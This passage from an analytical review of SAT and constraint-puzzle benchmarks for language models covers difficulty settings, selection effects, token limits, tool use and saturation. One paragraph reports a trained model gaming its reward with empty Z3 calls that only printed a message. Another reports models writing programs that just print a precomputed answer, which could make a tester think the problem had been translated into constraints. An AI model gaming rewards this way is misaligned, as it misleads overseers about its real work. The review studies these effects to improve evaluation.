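They conclude that NP-complete problems stay hard even after training, with a ceiling of about 40 to 45%, but GPT-OSS-20B reached 66.8% in their own table. NP-completeness is also a weak explanation for failures on SAT formulas with at most eight variables, and the hard suite includes Tower of Hanoi, which needs no search. They contrast these gains with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, where training on the test itself raised the same Qwen model from 83.2% to 99.1%. Because this compares training on the test questions with training on similar ones, it shows the value of a new seed but is little evidence of which benchmark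 is harder to learn.

Srivastava and colleagues regard learning a general strategy from similar problems as genuine learning, which their benchmark is meant to measure. This is reasonable if a tester wants to know whether a model can solve 3-SAT formulas. But if the tester uses 3-SAT as a sample of reasoning in general, such training makes the score much weaker evidence, because the model may have improved on little besides 3-SAT.

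A tester can't detect training on a puzzle generator by looking for copied questions. Such training also takes little computing power. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles in about 24 hours with eight graphics processors. Scores would be easier to interpret if developers said which puzzle generators they had trained on.

### How benchmarks set difficulty

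Hazra and colleagues varied clause density across the whole transition. Most other benchmarks use something simpler:

| Benchmark | What sets the difficulty | Range |
|---|---|---|
| SATBench | Number of clauses | 4 to 50 |
| SATQuest | Number of variables, with four clauses for each | 3 to 16 variables |
| BeyondBench, SAT task | Numbers of variables and clauses | 3 to 8 variables, 5 to 20 clauses |
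| ZebraLogic | Size of the grid, with solver conflicts as a second measure | 2 × 2 to 6 × 6 |
| MathConstraint | Parameter ranges, then selection of problems that defeat a leading model | 39 problem types |

None of these settings places formulas at the 3-SAT threshold. SATQuest has four clauses per variable, but the threshold of 4.267 doesn't apply to its formulas because their clauses vary in length and some contain a single literal. In BeyondBench, a formula with eight variables has at most 2.5 clauses per variable. At that maximum, if every clause has three literals, the formula has about 18 solutions on average, and a random guess succeeds about 7% of the time. Srivastava and colleagues mention moving closer to the phase transition as a way to make the task harder in future.

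Wei and colleagues found that the average accuracy of 22 models on SATBench fell from 76.3% on puzzles with 4 to 19 clauses to 53.3% on those with 31 to 50. But puzzles with more clauses also take more reading, which may explain some of the drop.

The number of variables in SATBench is even harder to interpret. Its puzzles average 35.8 variables but only 20.6 clauses, or fewer than 0.6 clauses per variable. In one puzzle from Sun and Meel, three scientists each study two phenomena in two settings, which gives 12 true/false variables and 4,096 assignments. But the four conditions mention only three of the variables, so only eight combinations matter. Benchmark papers often quote the size of the nominal search space, which can greatly exaggerate the work a puzzle requires.

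ZebraLogic's conflict counts come closer to measuring search, but they also rise with grid size. Pati and colleagues tested a related measure, the time a solver took on each problem. Within their main set, solver time was only weakly related to the models' accuracy (a correlation of −0.15 without tools and −0.14 with them). Harder settings lowered scores overall, but solver time did not identify which individual problems a model would fail.

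A benchmark's difficulty labels can fail to predict how well strong models score. Sun and Meel tested models on Enigmata, a collection of 36 kinds of puzzle sorted into easy, medium and hard. In October 2026 they reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored 72.0%, 72.3% and 73.2% on the three levels. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did decline as expected, from 78.2% on easy puzzles to 67.1% on hard ones.

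### An adaptive benchmark

MathConstraint is the most systematic attempt to keep a benchmark hard. A tester writes a profile that lists problem types, ranges for their parameters, the number of instances and a random seed. The program then samples parameters, encodes each problem for a solver, and gives the solver up to an hour to solve it. It drops problems that take longer and writes out the rest in English.

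In the next step, which is adaptive, six leading models attempt each candidate problem, and it enters the main set only if at least one of them fails. When models improve, the tester can widen the parameter ranges and repeat the process. In May 2026, Pati and colleagues published an easy set of 266 problems and a main set of 329. Without tools, the six models scored between 72.6% and 87.6% on the easy set and between 18.5% and 66.9% on the main set.

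| Model | Easy set | Main set | Main-set runs cut off | Main set if those runs had been right | Main set with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.6% | 66.9% | 55 | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 85.0% | 58.1% | 1 | 58.4% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2% | 51.7% | 31 | 61.1% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 42.6% | 128 | 81.5% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72.6% | 24.9% | 5 | 26.4% | 62.3% |
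| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2% | 18.5% | 16 | 23.4% | 70.5% |

The fall is partly due to harder problems. The solver's median time rose from 0.20 to 2.52 seconds, and the slowest 1% of problems took more than ten minutes, up from about 12 seconds. The main set also includes more types of problem.

Another part comes from the selection itself, which lowers scores without making any candidate problem harder. Suppose six models each solve 80% of the candidates, and the filter removes every problem that all six solve. If the models' errors are unrelated, the filter removes 26% of the candidates and each model scores 73% on the rest. If the models all fail on the same 20%, the filter keeps only those problems and every model scores zero.

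The token budget accounts for some of the fall too. Claude Opus 4.7 ran out of tokens on 128 of the 329 problems, more than two thirds of its failures. With a larger budget it could have scored anywhere from 42.6% to 81.5%, so its place below Grok 4.20 may reflect the limit more than its reasoning. The limit was nominally 16,384 tokens for every model but evidently did not apply equally, since Qwen3.6-Plus averaged about 52,000 tokens per problem and had only one run cut off. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has the lowest score in the table, ran without its extended thinking mode.

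In the easy set, GPT-5.5 solved only 76% of the satisfiable problems that came with part of the solution as a hint, but 95% of those that did not. Pati and colleagues did not give the models the same problems with and without hints, so the hinted ones may be harder types. The hints could also make a problem harder, because the fixed values are extra conditions that a model has to read and obey.

### What a test measures when models can run code

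A model that can run code may pass the problem to a solver. For small random 3-SAT formulas, this removes nearly all the difficulty, as the earlier experiment with GPT-4 Turbo and MiniSAT showed.

On richer problems, tools help a great deal, but models still fail some problems. Pati and colleagues let models make up to eight rounds of calls to a program that runs Python and includes several solvers. The six leading models' average score on the main set rose by 28 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 52. But GPT-OSS-120B fell from 39.5% to 36.5% with tools, and DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 82.7% to 71.8% on the easy set.

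Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote its own brute-force loops instead of using a solver in 60% of its calls, and GPT-5.5 did so in 47%. Many runs also needed several attempts to get the program right. When the researchers counted only answers reached within four rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score dropped from 70.5% to 33.7%. The 33.7% is a lower bound, because the model might have worked differently if it had known it had only four rounds.

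Tools can also nearly erase the differences between models. In 2025, Srivastava and colleagues tested models on BeyondBench's hard suite. Without tools, GPT-5 scored 50.3% and the much smaller GPT-5-nano scored 22.3%. With code, a calculator and web search, they scored 71.7% and 69.8%. The gap shrank from 28 points to about two, so the benchmark is measuring different abilities with and without tools.

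What remains is mainly translation, and Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, found that models are worse at it than the results above might suggest. They tested six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, on scheduling meetings, planning trips and ZebraLogic puzzles. Each model either solved the problem directly or wrote a program that would solve it, in ordinary Python or for the solver Z3. Writing a program gave worse results in 15 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, by the paper's summary. (Its separate figures for reasoning and other models add up to 16.)

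Accuracy fell in both conditions as the number of constraints rose, although translation should in theory scale better than search. The length of a correct program grows roughly in proportion to the length of the problem, while the number of possible solutions grows exponentially. In 10 of the 12 combinations the researchers checked for this decline, programs solved less than half as many of the most constrained problems as of the least constrained.

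Most of the errors in meaning examined by hand were constraints that the model had written down wrongly, such as a meeting time of 9:16 instead of 9:18. A solver can't catch such a mistake, because it solves whatever problem it receives. Some programs contained no search, because the model had worked out an answer in its reasoning and written a program that only printed it. A tester who looked only at the final answer would wrongly conclude that the model had translated the problem into constraints.

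Differences in design may explain the two studies' apparently conflicting results. Pati and colleagues chose short questions that require a large search, and let models run code repeatedly and inspect the results. Amonkar and colleagues chose everyday problems with more details to copy and less to search. They required models to write a program, and asked for a revision only if it crashed or found no plan. They also tested older models. We should expect code to help most when the main difficulty is searching for a solution, and least when it is reading the problem.

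Sun and Meel tried to train the translation step. They rewarded a model for a right answer and for a correct formula. They used Z3 to compare the model's formula with the original by looking for an assignment that satisfied only one of them. The penalty for a wrong answer was slightly larger than the reward for a right one, and "I don't know" scored zero, so guessing between yes and no lost points on average. The nine-billion-parameter model correctly answered 97.2% of 525 unseen SATBench puzzles. It wrote an equivalent formula for only 94.0%, so some right answers came from a wrong translation.

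Without the reward for a correct formula, the model learned to make empty calls that loaded Z3 and printed a message, which was enough to earn the reward for using a tool. Its accuracy was still 91.2%, although only 80.6% of its formulas were right. A wrong formula can still give the right yes-or-no answer, so a test of translation has to check the formula itself.

The model's improvement from 14.1% looks larger than it was, because fewer than 20% of its answers before training were in a format the grader could read. On Enigmata, which it had not trained on, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 59.9%. A version trained with tools on the same training puzzles, but not encouraged to use solvers, reached 47.9%. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the fully trained model gained less than two percentage points from an already high 86.7%. The gains from training therefore carried over to other constraint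 puzzles, but there is little sign of a broader improvement.

### How long the tests stay hard

SATBench has become much less useful for distinguishing between strong models. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 89.4% in May 2025. In October 2026, Sun and Meel reported 92.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 on their 525 test puzzles, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 56.0%. These scores are only roughly comparable with o4-mini's because the prompts and puzzle selection differ. The newer scores also combine short and long puzzles, so they don't show whether the long unsatisfiable ones, on which o4-mini scored 65.0%, are still hard.

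The best models may have little room left to improve on these tests. When Wei and colleagues checked 100 examples by hand, 97% of the translations from clause to sentence were accurate, so some of the models' remaining errors may come from puzzles whose text no longer matches the stored answer.

Scores on ZebraLogic have also risen. In early 2025, Lin and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved only 36.2% of its puzzles. Later that year, Amonkar and colleagues listed it among the datasets where scores were closer to saturation, although accuracy still fell on the more complex puzzles.

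A generator can always produce harder problems. By the earlier estimates for a model that backtracks in writing, a formula with 100 variables at the threshold takes about 8,400 tokens with an efficient branching rule. A formula with 200 variables takes about 209,000 tokens with an efficient rule and about 210 million with an inefficient one. A tester who bans tools can therefore always find a size at which every model fails. But at that size the score depends on how many tokens the tester is willing to pay for, and a test that every model fails doesn't distinguish between them.

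A tester can keep the rules for generating formulas fixed, rather than making the test harder each year, and report the largest formula size at which a model still solves half of them within a stated token budget. Generating new formulas from a secret seed would guard against memorization, and the score would have no built-in maximum. Testers could also compare models released years apart. MathConstraint's filter makes this difficult because each new release of the benchmark selects its problems based on the failures of a different group of models.
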